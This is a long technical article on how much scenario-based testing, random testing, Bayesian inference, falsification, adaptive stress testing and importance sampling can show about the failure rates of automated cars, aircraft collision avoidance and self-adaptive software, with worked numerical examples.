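A distance of 0 means that the scenario set and real traffic have the same share of each situation, and 1 means that they have no situations in common. Suppose 2% of real cut-ins leave a gap of 5 to 10 metres, 18% leave 10 to 20 metres and 80% leave more. A scenario set with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% has a distance of ½ (0.38 + 0.12 + 0.50), or 0.5. The tester may have chosen this mismatch deliberately, because close cut-ins reveal more about the car. If the real shares are known, the tester can reweight the results to match them when estimating a failure rate.

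How often each condition occurs in real driving is usually known only roughly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, therefore estimate these frequencies from a sample and prior beliefs, and report a range for the distance between the scenario set and real driving. Their example uses 1,600 synthetic scenarios that deliberately overrepresent difficult conditions, yet the distance comes out below 0.5%, apparently because the scenario set's own counts also serve as the sample of real driving. The method is sensible, but this result provides no evidence that it works on real data.

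Other measures give more weight to dangerous conditions. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) used a language model to suggest conditions in which a car might overlook a pedestrian. He weighted each condition by how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how likely people are to rely too much on the system. He excluded one suggestion, pedestrians at crossings, because simple image measurements could not identify it reliably. He selected the 200 highest-scoring images from a set of 1,000 camera images. The detector missed a pedestrian under one of the listed conditions in 98.5% of these, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images.

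The size of this improvement is largely due to how it was measured. Only 366 of the 1,000 images met any listed condition, so random selection could be expected to score at most about 37%, however bad the detector was. The detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random images and 87.3% in the selected ones, so by that standard the selected images were slightly easier. The exercise was more useful for showing where evidence was lacking. Only two of the 1,000 images counted as night scenes, so no selection from them could show how the detector performs in the dark. Hüger proposes reporting such gaps next to the results.

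All of these measures also depend on correct labels. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, trained a small model to recognise 68 types of traffic conflict in 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles. The model takes about 7 seconds per scene, while a person needs 10 to 15 minutes. It scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of conflicts it finds. The reference labels were mostly automated, so the score partly reflects agreement between two programs. As with an AI judge, false alarms matter most when the events are rare. If one type of conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes but the model wrongly reports it in one scene out of 10,000, the coverage report will list nine examples of it.

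### How full coverage can miss the fatal case

The car that learned to brake half a second later now needs a gap of about 7 metres. A tester divides the range from 5 to 50 metres into nine bins and tests one cut-in per bin, using a gap of 8 metres for the closest. The car passes all nine tests, which cover 100% of the bins. On the road, it hits a car that cuts in 6 metres ahead. Smaller bins would catch this failure, but the tester would need to know in advance where the car's behaviour changes.

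Refining the bins doesn't help if the dangerous factor isn't among the parameters. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. A scenario set built on the same assumption could include every combination of walking speed, lighting and crosswalk type, and achieve full coverage without containing her case.

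### Situations nobody has listed

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous for the system. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios and change the system until it handles them. The unknown hazardous ones are harder to address, because nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of. Random testing and automated search can find some of them, but only those the simulator can represent.

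A scenario catalogue offers little help in estimating how much it leaves out. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that experts' tags cannot reveal a kind of scenario for which no tag exists. It also describes a way to calculate how much data is enough. Engineers add an imaginary category with an assumed probability, then calculate how many recordings they would need to see every category at least once. For a category that makes up 0.1% of encounters, about 3,000 random encounters give a 95% chance of seeing it. Nobody knows how rare the rarest important category is, and one a hundred times rarer than this would require about 300,000 encounters.

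Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that this is the central difficulty for self-driving cars. Developers tend to drive until something surprises the car, fix the problem and repeat. Whether this works depends on how the surprises are distributed. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a surprise, so that 50,000 encounters produce roughly 50. If there are only ten types of surprise, all equally common, nearly all will have appeared, and fixing them removes over 99% of the problem. If there are 100,000 equally rare types, almost all 50 surprises will be different. Fixing every one removes only 0.05% of the problem, and the next 50,000 encounters will produce roughly 50 new surprises. Koopman expects the real world to be closer to the second case, with a long tail of events that are each very rare but together common.

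### The Good-Turing estimate

A developer can get some idea of which case applies by counting the types that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking work, and it estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen:

share of encounters of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / total encounters

If 40 types of situation have appeared once each in 20,000 encounters, the estimate is 40/20,000, or 0.2%. This is because those 40 encounters are the only ones whose type would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. In Koopman's terms, the ten-type world would leave almost no surprises seen only once after 50,000 encounters, so the estimate would be close to zero. The world with 100,000 types would leave about 50, which gives 0.1%, almost exactly the true share.

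For a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day, 0.2% means 200 encounters a day of types nobody has recorded. The estimate does not indicate how dangerous these are, and they could all be harmless or include most of the fatal encounters. A cautious developer will therefore count the whole 0.2% as possible failures in any overall bound. Chance also affects the figure, since another 20,000 encounters in the same traffic could easily have produced 30 or 50 such types instead of 40.

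The method assumes that the encounters are independent random draws from the traffic the car will meet. Twenty thousand encounters from one summer in Phoenix provide no estimate for winter in Oslo. Encounters on the same trip also tend to resemble each other. If a car passes the same unusual roadworks every morning for two weeks, a type that might have appeared once appears ten times, and the estimate falls even though the car has met no new types of encounter.

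The estimate also depends on people defining the types sensibly and recognising new ones. If the definition includes the colour of the other car, many more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If a labelling model must choose among 68 conflict types, it will assign a 69th to one of those, and the estimate will be too low. The types and their frequencies must also stay the same, so an estimate from last year's recordings won't reflect any later change in how people drive around automated cars.

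## Calculating what a series of passed tests shows

Suppose the car passes all 3,000 cut-ins that testers drew at random from the traffic it will meet, and the developer wants to claim that the car fails at most one cut-in in a thousand. The less likely a worse car would be to pass all 3,000, the more strongly the passes support this claim.

A car that fails with probability p in a random situation passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above ε, this is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests to make that number 5% or less:

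(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the number of passes needed, n, is 2,995, so 3,000 passes are just enough. For small ε, n is close to 3/ε, so a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% with ε = 0.001 increases n from 2,995 to 4,603.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible scenarios. Ten quantities with ten values each gave ten billion concrete cut-ins, far too many to run, but passing 2,995 chosen at random supports the claim as strongly as it would if there were only ten thousand. But the tester learns nothing about where the remaining failures are. The car could still crash every time a motorcycle cuts in at dusk, if such cases make up less than 0.1% of cut-ins.

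The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the claim is true. If a hundred developers each test a car that fails slightly more than once in a thousand cut-ins, about five cars will pass, and the claim will be false for all of them. The procedure also rejects many good cars. A car that fails once in 2,000 cut-ins, twice as good as the claim requires, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. To have a 75% chance, a car must be about ten times as good as the claim requires.

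### The cost of one failure

If the car fails once, the developer can still support the same claim with more tests. The chance of at most one failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each test fails with probability p = 0.001, the chance of seeing at most one failure falls to 5% after 4,742 tests, 1,747 more than if no failures were allowed. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300 tests.

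Before testing starts, the developer has to decide how many failures to allow. If the developer plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and only then extends the series to 4,742, the car gets a second chance to pass. A car with a failure rate of one in a thousand tests will then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Restarting the count from zero after each repair can be worse. If the repairs do nothing, each new series of 2,995 tests gives the same car another 5% chance of passing, and by the fourteenth attempt it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A safety case that reports only the successful series hides this. If a repair does work, the earlier passes came from a different version of the car, and how much they show about the repaired version is a separate problem.

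### Scenario theory and self-adaptive software

Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, apply the same formula to software that adjusts itself while running. They take it from scenario theory, a control engineering method that solves problems with infinitely many constraints by using a random sample of those constraints. A "scenario" in this theory is one random draw.

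Testers can measure how well the software did in each run and report the worst result, without setting a pass criterion in advance. For any software, there is some level of performance that only the worst 2% of runs would fall short of. If the worst result seen in n runs is better than that level, all n runs must have fallen outside the worst 2%, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ. The tester can therefore say, with confidence 1 − 0.98ⁿ, that at most 2% of runs would do worse than the worst result seen. This holds for any distribution of results, but the runs must be random draws from the conditions the software will meet.

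Testers therefore have to decide what to randomise. Mandrioli and Maggio's rule is to vary everything that affects performance and is unknown during development, above all the changes the software is supposed to adapt to, and to fix whatever will be fixed in use. Varying too much makes the bound needlessly pessimistic, and fixing something that will later vary means the bound won't hold in use.

The main example is a simulated service that monitors elderly people with chronic diseases and can change a drug dose or send an ambulance. Several providers offer each function, and any of them can fail. The adaptation layer keeps a weight between 1 and 1,000 for each provider, adds 50 after a success, subtracts 50 after a failure, and sends more requests to providers with higher weights. The tests randomised the number and type of requests, which providers were reachable and how reliable they were,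 and measured the average number of attempts a request needed.

After 500 runs, the worst average was 2.081 attempts. Since 0.98⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.00004, Mandrioli and Maggio could claim with confidence 0.99996 that the average will be at most 2.081 in 98% of cases. The worst run was the 226th, so stopping after 250 would have given the same 2.081, but with confidence of only 0.9936. To keep the higher confidence with 250 runs, they would have had to lower the 98% to about 96%. Stopping after 225 runs would have given 1.848, with confidence 0.989. The next run would have exceeded that figure without contradicting the claim, which allows one run in fifty to be worse.

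Each run includes the adaptation, so the guarantee covers the software together with its changing weights. But the guarantee applies only to averages over a whole run, so a run that averages two attempts per request could still include one in which a call for an ambulance took ten attempts.

Mandrioli and Maggio compare this with two older methods. Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the results of random runs, settled on about 1.45 attempts after only 25 runs. They object that it provides no general way to say how close that figure is to the truth, or how many runs are enough. Extreme-value theory fits a curve to the largest results and uses it to estimate how often even larger ones will occur. Here, the estimated chance of an average above 1.9 attempts depended on how many results they counted as large:

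| Results used for the fit | Estimated chance of more than 1.9 attempts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92% |
| 75 | 0.73% |
| 50 | 0.58% |
| 25 | 0.37% |

The theory gives no rule for choosing among these rows, which is a fair objection to using it for a guarantee. However, the fitted curve can estimate the chance of results worse than any yet seen, which scenario theory cannot. The comparison with Monte Carlo is less fair, because an average measures something different. If testers fix a limit in advance and count the runs that exceed it, ordinary statistics also gives an exact bound. For a single measured quantity, the scenario-theory result is equivalent to one that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

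A second experiment tested software that reroutes city traffic. The tests randomised the number of cars (800 to 1,200), their starting points and destinations, how sharply they accelerated and braked, and the drivers' preferences, but kept the road network the same. In 300 runs with the adaptation, the worst average trip took 3.02 times as long as it would have on empty roads. In 300 runs without it, the figure was 3.06. With 99.99% confidence, each figure is an upper bound for 97% of cases, but only in that city. Mandrioli and Maggio conclude that the adaptation brings no relevant benefit. The test only weakly supports this, since two systems can have similar worst cases and very different typical performance. Running both versions on the same random traffic and comparing them trip by trip would have been a better test of whether the adaptation helps.

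### Very low failure rates

Many safety requirements are much stricter than one failure in a thousand. Aircraft engineers often ask for a catastrophic failure probability of around 10⁻⁹ per hour or per flight, and two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that software achieves this.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

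They then rule out two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear, fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. In an experiment they reanalyse, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

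The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. Testers also can't establish independence by watching for joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence implies a joint failure about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably show none, and the engineers will credit the system with several hundred times the reliability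 it has.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by calculating what an observer ought to believe. If someone starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to give it the same chance of lasting another billion.

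The development method's record is another possible source of evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from one command and control system, testing nearly twelve times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, so confidence in the repaired system has to come from a new period without failures.

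The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, who in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the zero-failure formula gives

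n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years, assuming no deaths. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way.

These figures depend on choosing deaths as the measure. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Peter Bishop noted that by the same method, about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often. Crashes are a poor substitute for deaths if automated cars have fewer minor collisions but more severe ones. On the same list, Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that the RAND report cited neither of the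 1993 papers. He also quoted Philip Koopman's remark that others have since explored many limits to such calculations.

The three arguments show that testing in real time is too slow, but they don't show that a system's failure rate can never be known. A fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, so a company can learn the cars' death rate after release if it keeps the same software on the road for that long. Simulators can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that testing would take only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested with ten inputs a second. A claim of one failure in a billion scenarios requires 3 billion runs without a failure, which a thousand simulators could finish in about a year at ten seconds per run. The claim would then depend on the simulator being accurate to one part in a billion, which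 is harder to believe than the claim about the car itself.

Adaptation makes the task harder because the formulas assume a constant failure probability. Butler and Finelli point out that a system whose failure probability changes over time needs still more testing, since testers have to estimate that probability separately for each moment of interest.

Regulators have responded by requiring less reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety systems have to provide any further reliability needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class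 of software, while noting how difficult it is to show ultra-high reliability this way.

### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. They may have verified a simple emergency-braking monitor, or have a record of similar systems in service. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the tests (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. This gives the probability that the claim is true, which an ordinary confidence level does not.

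A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which requires more knowledge than anyone has. Assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve, but when the tests produce no failures, the curve's shape can largely determine the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, develop a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal of one failure in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

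For tests without a failure, the least favourable prior has a simple form. If the car meets the goal, it only just meets it, and if it misses the goal, it fails barely more often than the claim allows, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a good car. Let g be the goal, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and ε the claimed failure rate. After n clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least

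θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ]

With g = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, reaching 95% takes the following numbers of clean tests:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs over 2,000 fewer tests than the 2,995 of the ordinary calculation, while starting at 50% saves none. The last row shows the risk, since an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests and the claim then depends entirely on how they became sure.

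The history of similar systems is one possible source of confidence in a new one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence requires eight earlier systems from the same process, all of which met the goal. But showing by testing alone that even one of them failed at most once in 10,000 situations would have taken about 30,000 tests without a failure. This approach therefore makes sense only if the evidence already exists from years of ordinary service and the new system really resembles the old ones, which may not be true of a car that relies on a new kind of neural network.

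A 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, measured in deaths per mile, would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 69 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that strong prior confidence could make the required driving feasible, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Evidence from a different setting counts for much less than direct evidence. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

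### Estimating failure by situation

A single failure rate can hide a situation in which the system nearly always fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each. They then weight the estimates by exposure to get an overall figure. They tried this on a neural network that detects people in images from a large driving dataset:

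| Situation | People detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

The overall figure looks precise because it is based on nearly 25,000 people, but it doesn't show the result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, they got the same average, but with 21 times as much uncertainty by their measure. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

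With only 22 people in fog, the prior matters. Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate there at 22% with a pessimistic prior and 28% with an optimistic one, while in clear daylight the choice of prior makes almost no difference. A few easy daytime images wrongly labelled as fog also noticeably raise the estimate. The 22 people may provide less evidence than 22 independent cases would, because several could be in the same image and the same fog, where whatever hides one probably hides the others.

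### Combining the classes into one bound

Testers who run each class of scenario separately can combine the results into a single claim. If class k makes up a share wₖ of real situations, the tests bound its failure probability by uₖ, and a share w₀ of real situations belongs to no listed class, then

overall failure probability ≤ Σ wₖuₖ + w₀

The last term counts every unlisted situation as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini recommend being equally cautious about any assumption behind a calculation, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

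In the example below, the car passes 1,000 random tests in each of three classes of cut-in, and 0.2% of real encounters are of kinds that nobody has listed. A Good–Turing estimate can supply that last figure. For the bounds on the failure rate in all three classes to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 98.3%, which raises it from the usual 0.3% to 0.41%.

| Class | Share of encounters | Clean tests | Bound | Contribution |
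|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 5–10 metres | 2% | 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.01% |
| Gap of 10–20 metres | 18% | 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Gap above 20 metres | 79.8% | 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.33% |
| Unlisted | 0.2% | 0 | 100% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | 3,000 | | 0.61% |

More tests would lower the first three contributions, as would moving some existing tests to the wide gaps. But without evidence about how the car behaves in unlisted situations, no number of passes in the listed ones can bring the bound below the unlisted share of 0.2%. A developer who needs a bound of 0.1% has to list more kinds of situation or find evidence about the unlisted ones. For example, if a fallback that stops the car could be shown to prevent failure in nine out of ten unlisted situations, the last contribution would drop to 0.02%. The shares are also estimates, so a careful tester uses an upper limit for the unlisted share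 and sets aside part of the 5% for the chance that this limit is too low.

This floor comes from testing from a list. If the tester instead draws 2,995 encounters at random from real traffic, unlisted kinds turn up in the sample as often as they do on the road, and a clean record supports the 0.1% claim for all kinds of encounter together. Most encounters in random driving are easy, however, and the sample would include only about 60 gaps of 5 to 10 metres. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) models both approaches and finds that neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing always does better.

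### When the calculation does not apply

All of these bounds rely on independent random draws from the situations the system will meet, and most published scenario sets are not that.

When engineers pick scenarios by hand, no number of passes establishes a bound ε on the failure rate. A car could pass 3,000 chosen scenarios and still fail in a tenth of real encounters, because the scenarios may not be representative of real traffic. Choosing harder cases than the road would supply justifies some confidence, but calculating a bound from them requires the further assumption that a car that handles hard cases also handles easy ones. This assumption fails for a car that handles the hard cases but brakes for a road sign on an empty motorway. Testers can oversample hard cases and still estimate a failure rate if they draw scenarios at random with known probabilities and reweight the results, a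 method called importance sampling.

A series of passed tests shows less when the results depend on one another. Suppose a car faces 3,000 cut-ins over 30 trips, 100 on each, and the weather and road on a trip determine whether it passes all of them or none. The tester then has only 30 independent results. Thirty passes support a failure rate of at most 9.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent passes would support. Results from adaptive systems are dependent even when the test conditions are not, because what the software learned in one run affects the next. Mandrioli and Maggio suggest leaving a delay between tests of running software, but this helps only if the effect of earlier runs fades during the delay. Otherwise, testers have to reset the software and also draw its starting state at random.

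If the tests are random but come from the wrong distribution, the real failure rate can be higher than the tests suggest. How much higher depends on which situations are too rare in the test set. In the earlier set, gaps above 20 metres made up 30% of the tests but 80% of real cut-ins. If the car fails in at most 0.1% of cut-ins drawn from that set, all of the failures could involve wide gaps. The car would then fail in up to 0.33% of wide-gap cut-ins, and in up to 0.27% of real cut-ins. Leaving a situation out is much worse, because its whole share of traffic is added to the bound, like the unlisted share above.

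The missing situation can look ordinary. In a third experiment, Mandrioli and Maggio used 160 sports videos to test software that adjusts video compression, then checked what the results would have been without the videos in 1080p, a common resolution. Higher and lower resolutions remained in the set, so a tester could reasonably have expected the results to cover everything in between. But for the strategy that did best overall, the worst error in frame size was 40% larger in the 1080p videos than in any of the others.

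## Searching for rare failures

A few thousand random tests will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs in one in a million cut-ins. Testers may want to find such a failure so that engineers can fix its cause, or to estimate how often such failures happen. These aims need different methods, because a search can produce a crash within fifty runs without showing whether that crash would happen weekly or once in a century. Results from one method are often quoted as if they came from the other.

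### Following the score downhill

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system breaks a rule. It relies on the robustness score, which is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails.

1. Testers choose which parameters the search may change, and within what ranges.
2. The simulator runs one scenario and computes its score.
3. An optimisation algorithm uses the scores so far to pick new values that should lower the score.
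4. The loop repeats until a score falls below zero or the time runs out.

The car that learned to brake late needs a gap of 7 metres. It passed the earlier test of one cut-in per bin because the smallest gap tested was 8 metres. If the score is the distance left when the two speeds match, the car scores 13 metres for a cut-in at 20 metres, 3 for one at 10 and 1 for one at 8. An algorithm that follows this trend will try smaller gaps next and soon reach a collision.

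This works only if the score falls on the way to the failure. Suppose the car fails to detect a white lorry when the sun is at one particular angle and brakes normally at every other angle. The scores at nearby angles are all high, so the algorithm has no trend to follow and will find the failure only by luck. Having many parameters is also a problem. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) observes that falsification often scales badly when several vehicles can each take any path, and that many methods avoid this by searching only a few hand-picked variables.

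The lowest score may also belong to a scenario that hardly ever happens. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that a search can almost always find some failure, since an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late to be avoided. They therefore search for the most likely failure instead of the worst one.

### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability model of the disturbances around the system, such as gusts of wind or the steering of other drivers. The simulator advances in short steps, and at each step a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance. The algorithm improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward with three parts:

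- at every step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that unusual disturbances cost more than ordinary ones
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to the distance by which the system escaped

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the sequence with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in failure. Suppose the car would crash after either one violent swerve, with a probability of one in a million, or three mildly unusual moves, each with a probability of one in fifty. The three moves together have a probability of one in 125,000. In natural logarithms, they lower the total by 11.7 and the swerve lowers it by 13.8, so the algorithm selects the three moves.

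Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US aviation regulator supplied the prototypes as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not read, so they had the algorithm choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same flight, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying them. It keeps a tree of the seed sequences tried so far and concentrates on the promising branches, while still giving some runs to neglected ones.

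Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With 2,000 iterations for each encounter, they found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. In one near collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft.

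The algorithm chose disturbances to bring the aircraft together, so the 18% is not a collision rate. When engineers simulated almost six million encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 0.017% of them.

The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some, the system gave all three pilots the same climb rate, so the aircraft kept approaching each other without separating vertically. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft in a group of three receives contradictory messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this defect and were working on it.

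The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators with the same seeds, and rewarded the algorithm when one failed and the other didn't. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these paths, which came from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed in 39, which came from 22. The encounter counts give a better comparison because paths from the same encounter resemble each other.

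### What an empty search shows

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collisions. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm failed to find one. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *ScenicProver* that falsification gives no probabilistic guarantee.

The bounds for clean test series don't apply to a search, because they assume independent random draws and a search chooses each run based on earlier ones. Suppose a search makes 3,000 runs, most of them cut-ins with small gaps because the score led it there, and the car passes every time. The car might still crash whenever a motorcycle cuts in at dusk, even if such cases make up 5% of real cut-ins. A random sample of 3,000 real cut-ins would have contained about 150 of them.

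Engineers can check a search by planting faults in the system and counting how many the search finds. This makes it more informative when the search finds no real faults, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Failures that may not matter

Some of the near collisions would probably never happen. In several, two aircraft were flying level at safe altitudes until one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed, too late for any instruction to help. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, but pilots would then have received more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. Lee and colleagues add that these cases are even rarer than their model implies, because it omits the early warnings that make real pilots more careful.

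Unavoidable failures are also less useful for training. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a driving policy performed better after training on generated hazards that could be escaped than after training on hazards generated without that constraint.

However, developers shouldn't dismiss a failure merely because it looks strange. Uber's designers made no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Whether a failure matters depends on how much harm it does and how often its conditions occur in use, a frequency that testers can measure.

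The probability of a single failure path is a poor guide to how often a system fails. If a failure can happen in a million ways, each with a probability of one in a billion, it will occur about once in a thousand runs. Adaptive stress testing would rank each of those paths below a failure that can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million. To estimate the failure rate, testers have to add up the probabilities of all the paths, which requires sampling.

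### Importance sampling

If the failure probability is p, the share of failures in n random runs varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / np)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 would fail.

Importance sampling makes failures common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use, q(x) its probability in the tests, and F(x) equal 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it passes. Then

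p = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · F(x)

The fraction P(x)/q(x) is the scenario's weight. Testers draw n scenarios from q, add up the weights of those that fail, and divide by n.

For example, if gaps of 5 to 10 metres make up 2% of real cut-ins and a tester raises their share to 40%, each test at these gaps has a weight of 0.02/0.4, or 0.05. If 1,000 tests produce 20 failures, all at these gaps, the raw failure rate is 2% and the weighted estimate is 20 × 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.1%.

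Sampling from a different distribution can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the testers find a distribution under which 10% of runs fail, and every failing run has a weight of 0.00001. The estimate still averages one in a million, since 0.1 × 0.00001 is 0.000001, but the relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1n)), or 3/√n. It reaches 10% after 900 runs instead of 100 million.

Choosing such a good distribution requires knowing where the failures are, and testers who overlook some of them will usually get an estimate that is too low. Suppose the car has a second weakness that causes four failures in every million real cut-ins, so that the true failure rate is five in a million. Under the new distribution, this second kind of failure occurs only once in 100,000 runs, so the chance of seeing it in 900 runs is about 0.9%. In the other 99.1% of cases, the testers will report about one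 failure in a million, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. If the second kind of failure does occur, that single failure has a weight of 0.4 and raises the estimate to about 90 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is too low. If the new distribution never produces the second kind of failure, the average is too low as well.

Weights become hard to control when a scenario has many steps, because a scenario's weight is the product of one ratio per step. A 400-metre drive at motorway speed takes about 13 seconds. If other vehicles choose an action ten times a second, and the test environment changes the probability of each action by just 5%, the final weight can rise or fall by a factor of more than 500. A few failures with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

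### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, keep the weights under control by changing few of the simulation's probabilities. The surrounding vehicles follow models of recorded American driving. At selected moments, a formula identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would cause it, such as a sudden cut-in. A neural network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. Everything else keeps its natural probability, so most steps leave the weight almost unchanged.

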